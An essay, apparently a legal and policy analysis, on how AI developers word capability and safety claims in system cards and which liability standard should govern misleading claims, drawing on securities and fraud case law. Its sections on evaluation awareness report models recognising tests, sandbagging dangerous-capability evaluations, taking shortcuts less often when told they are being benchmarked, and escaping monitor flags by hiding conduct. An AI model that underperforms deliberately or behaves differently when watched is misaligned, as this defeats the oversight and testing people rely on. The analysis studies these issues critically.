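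The GPT-6.2 results show that a score of zero on one task may reveal little about performance on related tasks. Infobae reports that neither model could attack a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. If each challenge counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 18%. But in an internal test using recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, Astra ran code of its own choosing on the target in 53.5% of attempts. OpenAI rated both models Critical despite the unsolved challenges.

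### A trial that found no significant difference

Studies of human volunteers raise the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience do work related to making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance.

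The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The p-value was 0.759, so "no significant difference" is an accurate description.

"No uplift" is inaccurate because the trial cannot show that there is no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the trial is compatible with anything from about 1.6% to 17% succeeding with it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

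Other results suggest some benefit. After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any benefit. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But the interval includes no effect and some harm, so "AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed" would also claim too much. Anyone quoting the figure should add that it comes from a post-hoc analysis, as Hong and colleagues do. Harkonen's press release did not disclose this about its own analysis.

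Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. Even that is a little stronger than the main result supports, though they acknowledge that the small number of completions limits what the trial can show. To claim there was no meaningful uplift, a developer would have to decide beforehand how much uplift would matter, say a ratio of 1.5, and then run a trial large enough to put the whole interval below that threshold.

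The trial also used models from mid-2025, and its participants varied widely in how much they used them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. A developer that cited the trial in a system card for a late-2026 model without giving the trial's date would be telling a half-truth, because the trial tested different models.

### Whether a model behaves the same outside the test

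These calculations assume that the model tries as hard in the test as it would for a real user, and alignment claims assume that it behaves the same way in both settings. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, puts both assumptions in doubt.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a model's awareness of being tested could distort a result. The model might behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a capability test, it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluation can therefore make a model look safer, more dangerous or less capable than it is.

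Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked them to identify which were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big companies scored higher than its predecessors. The experiment measures how well models can recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on it.

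Some models bring up the possibility that they are being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, since it may do so without mentioning it.

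Evidence about the effect on behaviour is less consistent. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November, reports an experiment in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it compares the models in only one environment, chosen because it had been especially revealing before. Still, a developer that ran both versions of the prompt and published only the 7% figure would give readers a badly mistaken idea of how the model behaves.

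*SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found a smaller difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. Experiments that alter a model's internal signals are better evidence of causation. Li and colleagues cite several in which changing signals related to evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour.

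Developers have begun to disclose the problem. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and might deliberately underperform on dangerous-capability tests, with or without instructions to do so. OpenAI acknowledges in its card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show.

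Readers need to know how often a model recognises a test and how its behaviour changes when it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. It found signs of this in 43% of its automated behavioural audits, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. Without that estimate, a reader cannot adjust the alignment results to account for the effect in those audits. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, also warns that safety claims can mislead unless they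 specify which kind of awareness the developer measured.

Checks for sandbagging have the same weakness as other searches that find nothing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz, who reviews each major system card, quotes Anthropic's account of using a model to grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. If such a check found no cases, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.3%. But that bound would apply only to sandbagging the grader could recognise, and a model that underperformed without leaving any sign would pass.

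### How system cards word the claim

Developers rarely write that a model simply cannot do something. Their usual phrases claim less, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Wording | What it claims | When it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "We cannot rule out" the capability | The evidence does not exclude it | The developer has already seen the model do it |
| "We see no indication" of the capability | The search found no sign | The testers hardly looked, or ignored a sign |
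| The model does not reach the threshold | The model falls short of the developer's definition | Readers assume a broader definition |
| The model "does not have this capability" | A fact about the model itself | A method available at the time brings it out |

After a run of failures, a developer can almost always say truthfully that it "cannot rule out" a capability, however alarming that sounds, because no finite number of failures brings the upper bound on the model's success rate to zero. The statement becomes a half-truth when the developer knows more than it admits. If the example report's writer had seen the 5 successes in 20 attempts and written only that the company could not rule out the capability, readers would have thought the question was still open.

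In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports "no indication" that the model can "develop novel offensive capabilities" in cybersecurity. It also says it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. Both statements describe the result of a search, so readers can weigh them only if they know how hard the company looked.

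Anthropic writes that it treats Opus 5.5 as having the biological weapons capabilities in its lower category, which concerns known weapons, but not those in its higher category, which concerns novel ones. "Treat" describes a decision about safeguards and leaves some doubt about the model's actual ability. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses the same verb only for the worrying findings. It writes that it is "treating" the models as High capability in cybersecurity and biology, but that "none of them reach" its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI words the reassuring finding more definitely, but the wording alone doesn't show that the evidence for it was stronger.

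A threshold claim also depends on a definition that the developer can change. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could significantly help people trying to make them, but was revised to require that the model be able to substitute for scarce human expertise. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to meet and objects that Anthropic described the change as a clarification in its card. If he is right, the same model could meet the old threshold but not the new one. A developer that compared two models against "the threshold" without mentioning such a revision would probably mislead readers about the trend.

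Comparative claims avoid some of these difficulties because they don't require anyone to define a safe level. OpenAI reported that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is valid only if the monitor is equally good at catching both models, since a model that was better at hiding its conduct would also receive fewer flags.

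### When an opinion is misleading

Most of these statements are at least partly expert opinions, and an honest expert can be wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court set out a detailed test for such cases in American securities law in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing home residents, stated in a share offering document that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under section 11 of the Securities Act, which applies to misleading statements in such offering documents even when the company did not intend to deceive anyone.

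The Court held that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. In its example, a chief executive says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, not knowing that a competitor launched a higher-resolution one a month before. Her statement is untrue even though the mistake is innocent. If she had said "I believe" and meant it, the statement would have been true, because she would have been admitting that she might be mistaken.

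An opinion can still lead to liability in three ways:

- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- It contains a false fact, as when the executive says she believes her televisions are the best because they use a patented technology, and they do not.
- It omits facts about the speaker's inquiry or knowledge, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would take from the opinion.

The third matters most for system cards. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful implies that it has made some meaningful legal inquiry. Investors also expect an opinion that "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time", but they do not expect every known fact to support it. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company could omit the doubts, even if the junior lawyer later proved right. Readers also consider hedges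 elsewhere in the document, and they expect more investigation behind a specific opinion than behind a vague one.

*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute, so it does not bind a court applying the state AI laws. But the Court noted that its reasoning also appears in the general law of misrepresentation, where an opinion from someone with special knowledge often implies that they know facts that justify it. A developer usually knows far more about its model than the people reading its statements, so a state court could easily use the same approach to decide whether a claim that a model cannot do something is misleading. The good-faith exception would be a separate question.

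The Second Circuit showed the limits of the third route a year later in *Tongue v. Sanofi*. Sanofi had made optimistic statements about when the FDA would approve Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug. Proskauer explains that the investors who sued held rights whose value depended on the drug reaching certain milestones. Sanofi had not told them that the FDA had repeatedly raised concerns about its single-blind trials, in which some of the people involved know who is receiving the drug. Engelmayer's trial court opinion, *AG Funds, L.P. v. Sanofi*, recounts an allegation that the agency had warned the drug's earlier developers that the trials "will not provide substantial support" for an application. According to Hunton's *Applying Omnicare*, the FDA first rejected the drug, then approved it without a further trial, but too late for the investors to receive their approval payments.

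The investors lost on appeal. According to Justia's summary, *In re Sanofi Sec. Litig* (2016), the court reasoned that the investors were sophisticated, the FDA's preference for double-blind trials was public, and the FDA's comments did not conflict with what Sanofi had said. A company need not disclose a fact merely because it weighs against the company's projections.

### The confident half of the example report

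In the example report, the developer wrote that its model "does not have this capability". This presents a conclusion as a fact, as the executive's first statement about her televisions did. Adding "we believe" would change the analysis, though it would help some authors more than others.

| Author | "Does not have this capability" | "We believe it does not have this capability" |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the 5 out of 20 | False | False, because the author did not believe it |
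| Was warned | False | Misleading, because it omits the warning and the failure to follow it up |
| Never asked | False | Probably misleading, because readers would expect a check for other results |
| Was careful | True or false, depending on what "capability" means | True, and not misleading |

The hedge protects an author whose opinion had a sound basis and proved wrong only because someone later invented a new technique. It gives little protection to an author who made no inquiry. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court considered an executive who sincerely praised her company's televisions without reading any competitor's specifications, and concluded that her sincerity would not protect her under section 11. The opinion also refers to information in the company's possession, which would include a result held by another of its teams.

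The developer would have a weak defence if it relied on *Sanofi* to argue that the 5 out of 20 result merely cut against its opinion. Sanofi was predicting a regulator's decision, and a regulator with doubts about a trial may still approve the drug, as the FDA eventually did. The developer was describing what its model could already do, and the other team had seen the model do it. Many readers of a system card are also less expert than Sanofi's investors, and no public source would have alerted them to the missing result.

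*Sanofi* would be more useful if the other team's score had been 2 out of 20 and the developer had written "we believe the model is below our threshold". Two successes would be evidence against that opinion but would not contradict it. The same is true of one evaluator's hunch that the model could do better, which is like the junior lawyer's doubts, though a verified success is harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

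The test works in much the same way for a claim that a model will not do something. Suppose a developer writes "we believe the model behaves in use as it does in our tests", but has internal results showing that signs of evaluation awareness influenced the model's choices in 43% of its audits. The developer would be omitting a fact about the basis of its opinion that most readers would want to know and that is hard to reconcile with the claim. If the developer published the figure beside the claim and admitted that it did not know the effect, readers could decide how much to discount the opinion. The statement would then be much harder to call misleading, even if the model later behaved worse than in the tests.

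## The case for punishing only knowing falsehoods

Almost nobody objects to punishing a developer that lies about how dangerous its model is, and supporters of a knowing standard would punish only that. They argue that evaluation is too unsettled for courts to punish mistakes, because honest experts disagree about how hard testers should push a model and how much a low score proves. A court applying a standard of reasonable care would have to choose between methods that evaluators still argue about, while a court applying a knowing standard would only have to find out what the speaker believed.

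A knowing standard also gives developers clear notice. A company cannot be certain that a judge will approve of its testing methods several years later, but it can always avoid publishing a sentence it knows is false. Supporters also predict that developers who fear punishment for honest errors will say less, though this prediction needs evidence of its own.

The argument for punishing only knowing falsehoods is much stronger for conclusions than for plain facts. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a model has a capability, but not about whether a log shows 0 successes or 3. A standard that requires knowledge protects a developer that carelessly miscounts its own results as fully as one that turns out to be wrong in a scientific dispute.

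### Who has argued for it

In July 2025 SB 53's ban had no exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked lawmakers to add an intent standard. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month, quotes their letter, which proposed "intentionally" or at least "intentionally or recklessly". The groups explained that acting intentionally requires a conscious aim, not just awareness of what one is doing. Their preferred standard was therefore narrower than a knowing standard, and might excuse an author who knew a claim was false but published it only to meet a deadline. Their fallback was wider than a knowing standard because it included recklessness.

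Another opponent quoted in the July analysis warned that vague definitions of risk could penalise responsible developers in a fast-moving field. The analysis also mentions that some public comments about third-party testing cited "the lack of evaluation standards and broader measurement science".

Lawmakers had added the good-faith exception by September, but the Chamber and two technology trade groups still objected to the penalties. The three groups wrote that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error "risks punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes", according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

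The committee had proposed a compromise in July. A developer could be liable without knowing that it had broken the law, but knowledge would greatly increase the maximum penalty:

| | No material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | Material risk created |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing violation | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Knowing violation | $100,000 | $1 million, then $10 million for each later violation |

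Under the proposed penalty tiers, a developer that corrected its first violation of the mildest kind within 30 days would have paid nothing. Lawmakers later dropped the tiers, and the penalty now depends on the violation's severity. The proposal still weakens the case for punishing only knowing falsehoods, because it shows that a law can punish lies much more heavily than mistakes without exempting every mistake.

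The first version of New York's RAISE Act already contained the word "knowingly", so opponents had less reason to ask for it. Trade associations did complain of an "exceptionally broad" liability standard in a joint letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), but they meant developers' responsibility for harm caused by other people's misuse of their models.

The idea also came up in the debate over SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. An earlier draft required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Y Combinator, a startup investor, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, replied that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model's performance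 are not perjury. As Brookings explains, a person commits perjury in California only by wilfully stating as true something they know is false. Lawmakers still replaced the perjury clause with civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government.

Wiener's reply shows how a knowledge requirement can reassure honest researchers. The requirement matters most when they could go to prison, so the case for it is weaker under SB 53, where the worst outcome is a civil penalty against a company.

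### "Knowingly and willfully"

Section 1001, the federal false-statements law, is a well-established model for a knowing standard. It applies only to someone who acts "knowingly and willfully", and the usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. The speaker must know that the statement is false and, as the Justice Department accepted in 2014, that making it is unlawful, but need not know which law it breaks.

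The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Yermian* (1984) that the speaker does not have to know that the matter falls under federal jurisdiction. The defendant worked for a defence contractor and had lied on a security questionnaire. A developer's employee who knowingly gave a contractor a false test result could therefore be guilty without realising that the contractor would pass it to a federal agency.

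Under section 1001, prosecutors must prove knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil case, an attorney general would usually have to show only that knowledge was more likely than not. A state civil law limited to knowing falsehoods would therefore be easier to enforce than section 1001.

People can also try to avoid knowledge. The leading case on this is *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers and copied it. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer found no problem. But SEB had a patent, and sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe it. A claim of inducement requires knowledge of the infringement.

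The Supreme Court ruled against Pentalpha. It held that a person is wilfully blind, and counts as knowing a fact, if they believe there is a high probability that it exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Being aware of a serious risk is not enough, which separates wilful blindness from recklessness.

A developer would be acting much like Pentalpha if it suspected that a better-equipped team had got the model to complete the tasks, but hired an outside expert to approve its claim that the model could not do them and told the expert nothing about that team. The expert's approval would then be evidence against the developer.

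### How far free-speech law supports the standard

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including some false speech. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made his lie a crime.

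Four of the justices wrote that constitutional protection has no general exception for false statements. Even in some defamation and fraud cases, they said, falsity alone may not be enough, and the statement must be "a knowing or reckless falsehood". A developer could cite this passage against any law that punishes honest errors. But the justices treated recklessness the same as knowledge, so the passage supports the trade groups' fallback better than it supports a rule limited to knowing falsehoods.

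*Alvarez* also has limited bearing on commercial claims. The defendant seems to have gained nothing from his lie except perhaps some respect. The four justices thought it well established that the government may restrict false claims made to commit fraud or obtain money, and they did not question section 1001. Courts have long held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A press release that promotes a model to customers probably counts as commercial speech. A technical report or an executive's interview about the dangers of AI is harder to classify.

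Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan provided the votes needed for a majority, but they applied a more lenient test. They suggested that Congress could write a narrower law, such as one covering lies that cause specific harm or are especially likely to. The state AI bans look fairly narrow by that measure because they cover limited subject matter. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Breyer's opinion gives less protection to lies about easily verifiable facts than to claims about subjects such as history or the social sciences. A developer would therefore have a better constitutional argument for defending its conclusion that a model lacks a capability than for defending a wrong count of successes.

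The government's Harkonen brief discussed *ONY*, a case about such conclusions. ONY and Chiesi sold competing drugs for the lungs of premature babies. Chiesi paid for a study, and the resulting journal article reported that babies given ONY's drug were 49.6% more likely to die than those given Chiesi's. ONY alleged that the article's authors had deliberately left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital, which would have shown that Chiesi's patients were healthier to begin with.

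The Second Circuit ruled against ONY in *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* Lynch (2013) wrote for the court that conclusions about contested scientific questions are more like opinions than facts for this purpose, and that courts are "ill-equipped" to referee such disputes. Bexis (2013), quoting the holding, says it protects conclusions on matters where scientists legitimately disagree, if they are drawn from "non-fraudulent data, based on accurate descriptions of the data and methodology". Chiesi could also quote the article in its promotions, as long as the excerpts did not mislead readers about the article's conclusions.

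A developer's comparison between the missing hospital data and the missing 5 out of 20 in the example report would be weak, because the article's authors had already presented the hospital data at a conference, and ONY's doctors later published rebuttals in the same journal. Nobody outside the developer could have found the other team's result or criticised its omission. Lynch treated falsified data differently partly because even experts could not easily detect it, and they could not easily detect a hidden test run either.

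The decision is also an awkward precedent for punishing only knowing falsehoods. ONY had alleged deliberate deception and still lost, so the ruling protects certain scientific conclusions regardless of what their authors knew. It gives no reason to excuse a developer that carelessly misdescribes its data.

Lawyers disagree about how far *ONY* extends to advertising. Morrison, in *Fifth Circuit Clarifies the Law on False Advertising Involving "Scientific Debates"*, reads it as a decision about noncommercial speech and warns against extending its sweeping language. In *Eastman Chemical Co. v. PlastiPure, Inc.* (2014), the Fifth Circuit refused to apply it to advertisements claiming that a competitor's plastic could have hormonal effects. The advertisements were aimed at customers and lacked a scientific article's full account of data and methods. The law professor Tushnet (2013) observes that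 courts sometimes treat blog posts as too lowly to make factual claims, and that *ONY* now treats some journal articles as too elevated to make them. A system card falls somewhere between a scientific article and an advertisement. A detailed one resembles an article, though without peer review, while a one-line safety claim on a sales page is much closer to the plastic advertisements.

### The four authors under a knowing standard

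Under a knowing standard, an author who knew the statement was false is liable. But the author might say that they had read the result and honestly thought it was invalid, perhaps because the model had used shortcuts. If the court believes this, the author has a complete defence, even if no competent evaluator would have agreed. A court is less likely to believe an implausible explanation, but the standard still favours people who can convince themselves that a result is invalid.

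The author who was warned is liable only if they were wilfully blind. A court would ask first whether they thought that results contradicting the claim very probably existed, and then whether they deliberately avoided learning of them. Telling the colleague not to send the logs would count as deliberate avoidance, but it is less clear that leaving a message unopened would. An author who saw a real but modest chance of a problem and published anyway was reckless, and is not liable under this standard.

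Under a knowing standard, an author who never asked colleagues whether they had tested the same model is not liable, because the author had no suspicion to suppress. The standard treats this author the same as one who checked thoroughly and whose claim came into doubt only months later. Supporters accept this because the standard keeps courts out of disputes about testing methods. But a court would not need to settle any such dispute to see that the first author should have asked.

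### When no single employee knows

A knowing standard works best when the same person runs the test and writes the report. At a large developer, one team may run the test, another may write the system card, and an executive may approve it. If the card's author never asks about the test results, the company may make a claim that its own results contradict, though perhaps no employee knows that the claim is false.

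Some courts have attributed employees' combined knowledge to their company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the required reports. The First Circuit approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, because companies divide work and knowledge into small parts. The offence also had to be wilful, and the court held that the jury could infer wilfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties.

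In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to pool employees' knowledge to prove that a company acted knowingly under the False Claims Act. Science Applications had assured the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest, although it had relationships with businesses that might benefit from its advice. The court objected that pooling could make a company liable when no individual employee had the required state of mind.

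Pooling employees' knowledge would make the developer liable in the case of the author who never asked, but it is hard to reconcile with the main argument for a knowing standard. If only lies should be punished, a company whose employees all spoke honestly does not deserve punishment. Without pooling, however, a developer is less likely to be held liable if its evaluators and writers do not talk to each other. A reasonable compromise is to treat the company as knowing when managers deliberately kept the teams apart, which is wilful blindness by the organisation.

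Courts can also infer that someone senior knew a statement was false, even if nobody names the guilty executive. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. Anyone senior enough to approve that announcement would have known the truth. The inference would be similarly strong if an AI developer announced that its flagship model had passed every internal safety test when it had failed them all, but much weaker if the developer misstated one research team's score of 5 out of 20.

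Supporters of a knowing standard reply that AI developers leave plenty of evidence. Internal messages can show what an author had read, and Harkonen's remark about slicing the data shows how damaging such evidence can be. Test logs show when a run took place and that the result existed, but not that the author knew about it. Records of who opened the results file would be better evidence of that.

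Whistleblowers can supply evidence of what a developer knew, and the September analysis notes that SB 53 protects employees who report misrepresentations in a framework or transparency report. The protection covers only employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a member of an ordinary research team might not qualify. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protection, which leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* reports that a federal bill that would override state safeguards gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

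SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and to give them monthly updates on the investigation. Suppose a member of the other team used this channel to report the 5 out of 20. Once managers had read the report and understood that it conflicted with the system card's claim, they would be making a knowingly false statement if they repeated the claim. The report would not prove that the author had lied when the system card first appeared.

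## The case for including recklessness

Under a knowing standard, a developer that suspects its tests are weak may be better off not running stronger ones. A contrary result would prevent it from publishing a reassuring claim, but if it never runs the tests, it can publish the claim and later say truthfully that it knew of no such result. Wilful blindness requires a belief that a contrary result very probably exists, so an evaluator who sees a 30% chance that another team got a worse result, and publishes without asking, would probably escape liability.

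A recklessness standard makes an evaluator liable for stating something as fact despite knowing of a serious risk that it was false. An evaluator who honestly believed the claim would not be liable, even if a more careful colleague would have had doubts. Courts would still mostly ask what the evaluator believed, so they would seldom have to choose between testing methods.

### Honest belief and indifference to the truth

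The classic definition comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In 1883 the directors of a Plymouth tramway company issued a prospectus saying that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. But its Act of Parliament allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent except on certain stretches of line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

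Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He thought recklessness was a form of speaking without belief, because someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true can have no real belief in it. By "careless" he meant indifferent to the truth. A speaker who checks a statement badly but believes it is careless in the ordinary sense, which Herschell considered very different from fraud.

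The directors won. Most of them knew about the consent requirement but assumed that the Board would agree as a matter of course, since it had seen the company's plans and Parliament had passed the Act. Their mistake was easy to make. A general who reported to the Board on the tramway described the company's rights just as inaccurately.

Herschell did not let defendants escape liability merely by swearing that they had believed what they wrote. If a belief had no reasonable basis, a court might conclude that the defendant had not really held it. A speaker who had "shut his eyes to the facts" was as fraudulent as one who knew the statement was false. The speaker's motive was irrelevant, so an evaluator who publishes a claim without believing it could not use a launch deadline as a defense.

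According to LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*, the decision is still the basis of the English law of deceit, though Parliament soon passed the Directors Liability Act 1890 to address the gap it left. American courts have also widely adopted Herschell's definition.

### Recklessness in American securities law

American investors who sue for securities fraud usually rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, the rule at issue in *Macquarie*. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough for such a claim. Ernst & Ernst audited a small Chicago brokerage whose president, Leston Nay, had persuaded customers to invest in high-yield accounts that did not exist. The fraud came to light in 1968, when Nay killed himself and left a note describing the accounts as "spurious".

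The customers argued that a proper audit would have uncovered an odd office rule that only Nay could open mail addressed to him, even if it arrived while he was away. They accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence" but expressly did not accuse them of fraud. The Court ruled against the customers because the statute's language, including words such as "manipulative" and "contrivance", described intentional wrongdoing.

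The Supreme Court left open in a footnote whether recklessness could be enough. Federal appeals courts have since accepted that it can, including the Second Circuit in *Rolf v. Blyth, Eastman Dillon & Co.* (1978). By 2007, a law-firm note, Mondaq's *Supreme Court Clarifies Securities Fraud Standards*, described the required state of mind as "embracing recklessness".

In 1995, Congress made such claims harder to bring by requiring investors to set out, at the start of the case, specific facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of the required state of mind. The Harvard Law Review's *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007) recounts how appeals courts disagreed about what this meant until the Supreme Court decided *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007). The Court held that the inference must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference", so the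 case goes ahead if guilty and innocent explanations are equally convincing.

Investors who knew only what was in the example report would struggle to pass this test. Suppose an outside team later showed that the model could complete 5 of the 20 tasks with better tools. The most natural explanation might be that the developer's testers had never tried those tools. If a former employee also said that the author had received a warning before publication, recklessness would become at least as plausible as an honest mistake. The *Tellabs* test applies to private securities suits, so an attorney general enforcing the state AI laws would not have to meet it.

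### What the speaker believed at the time

The False Claims Act applies only to people who act "knowingly", but it defines that word to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A statute that requires "knowing" conduct can therefore also cover recklessness. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a company could escape liability by pointing to an innocent reading of an ambiguous term when it had not believed that reading itself.

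SuperValu and Safeway, which ran pharmacies, had to report their "usual and customary" drug prices to public health insurance programmes. After Walmart began selling a month's supply of many drugs for $4 in 2006, both companies offered to match competitors' prices. The people suing them alleged that most cash customers were soon paying the discounted prices for many drugs, while the companies kept reporting the higher ones. For one cholesterol drug, Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales but reported prices as high as $108.

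There was also evidence that the companies understood the problem. A firm that administered drug benefits had told both of them that "usual and customary" meant the discounted price. SuperValu executives described their discount programme in emails as a "stealthy approach". A Safeway document warned employees not to write to stores about the price matching.

The Seventh Circuit had considered all this irrelevant. It held that a company could not have acted knowingly if its conduct fitted any objectively reasonable reading of the phrase that no clear authority had ruled out, whether or not the company believed that reading when it submitted its claims. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule. It held that knowledge depended on what the company believed at the time, not on a reading its lawyers came up with afterwards. It sent the cases back without deciding what the companies had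 believed.

The Court gave the example of a driver who sees a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The driver might not know from the sign alone how fast is too fast. But if a police officer has said that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable, and every other car is doing 48, the driver can hardly excuse driving at 80 by arguing that somebody else might have understood the sign differently.

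Evaluation reports contain many terms as vague as "usual and customary". Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards when a model "can complete" at least 4 of 20 tasks. Its evaluators have always counted a task as completed if any of ten attempts succeeds, and by that count the new model completes 5. The system card states that the model can complete only 3, the number it solved in most of its attempts, and concludes that no extra safeguards are needed. When the attorney general investigates, the company's lawyers argue that "can complete" may reasonably mean "completes reliably".

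Under the Seventh Circuit's rule, that argument would have settled state of mind in the company's favour. Under the *SuperValu* approach, a court would look at the evaluators' messages and at how the company had counted successes before. If earlier system cards had used the stricter count, or the company had sincerely adopted it before seeing the scores, that would be evidence of an honest belief. If the evaluators had objected that the company was changing the definition to get under the threshold, the lawyers' reading would not help the company.

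The lawyers could still use their reading to argue that the sentence was true. If a court agreed, and the sentence was not otherwise misleading, the company's beliefs would not matter. A developer can avoid much of this dispute by defining "can complete" in the system card. Readers would then know what the 3 meant, and the company would have a dated record of its own interpretation.

### Conscious and obvious risks

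*SuperValu* describes a reckless person as one who is "conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that a claim is false but submits it anyway. This is subjective recklessness, because it depends on what the person actually noticed. Objective recklessness also covers a risk so obvious that the person should have noticed it. The Court noted in a footnote that some areas of civil law use the objective version, but it did not decide whether the False Claims Act does.

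Lawyers quickly saw that the subjective definition might help defendants. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds That False Claims Act Requires Subjective Inquiry* (2023) suggests that the ruling may turn out better for defendants than early reports implied. Stevens & Lee's *Supreme Court's Decision in SuperValu May Benefit Defendants* reports that the health insurer Cigna soon used the ruling to argue that the government had not alleged the necessary facts about what Cigna actually knew.

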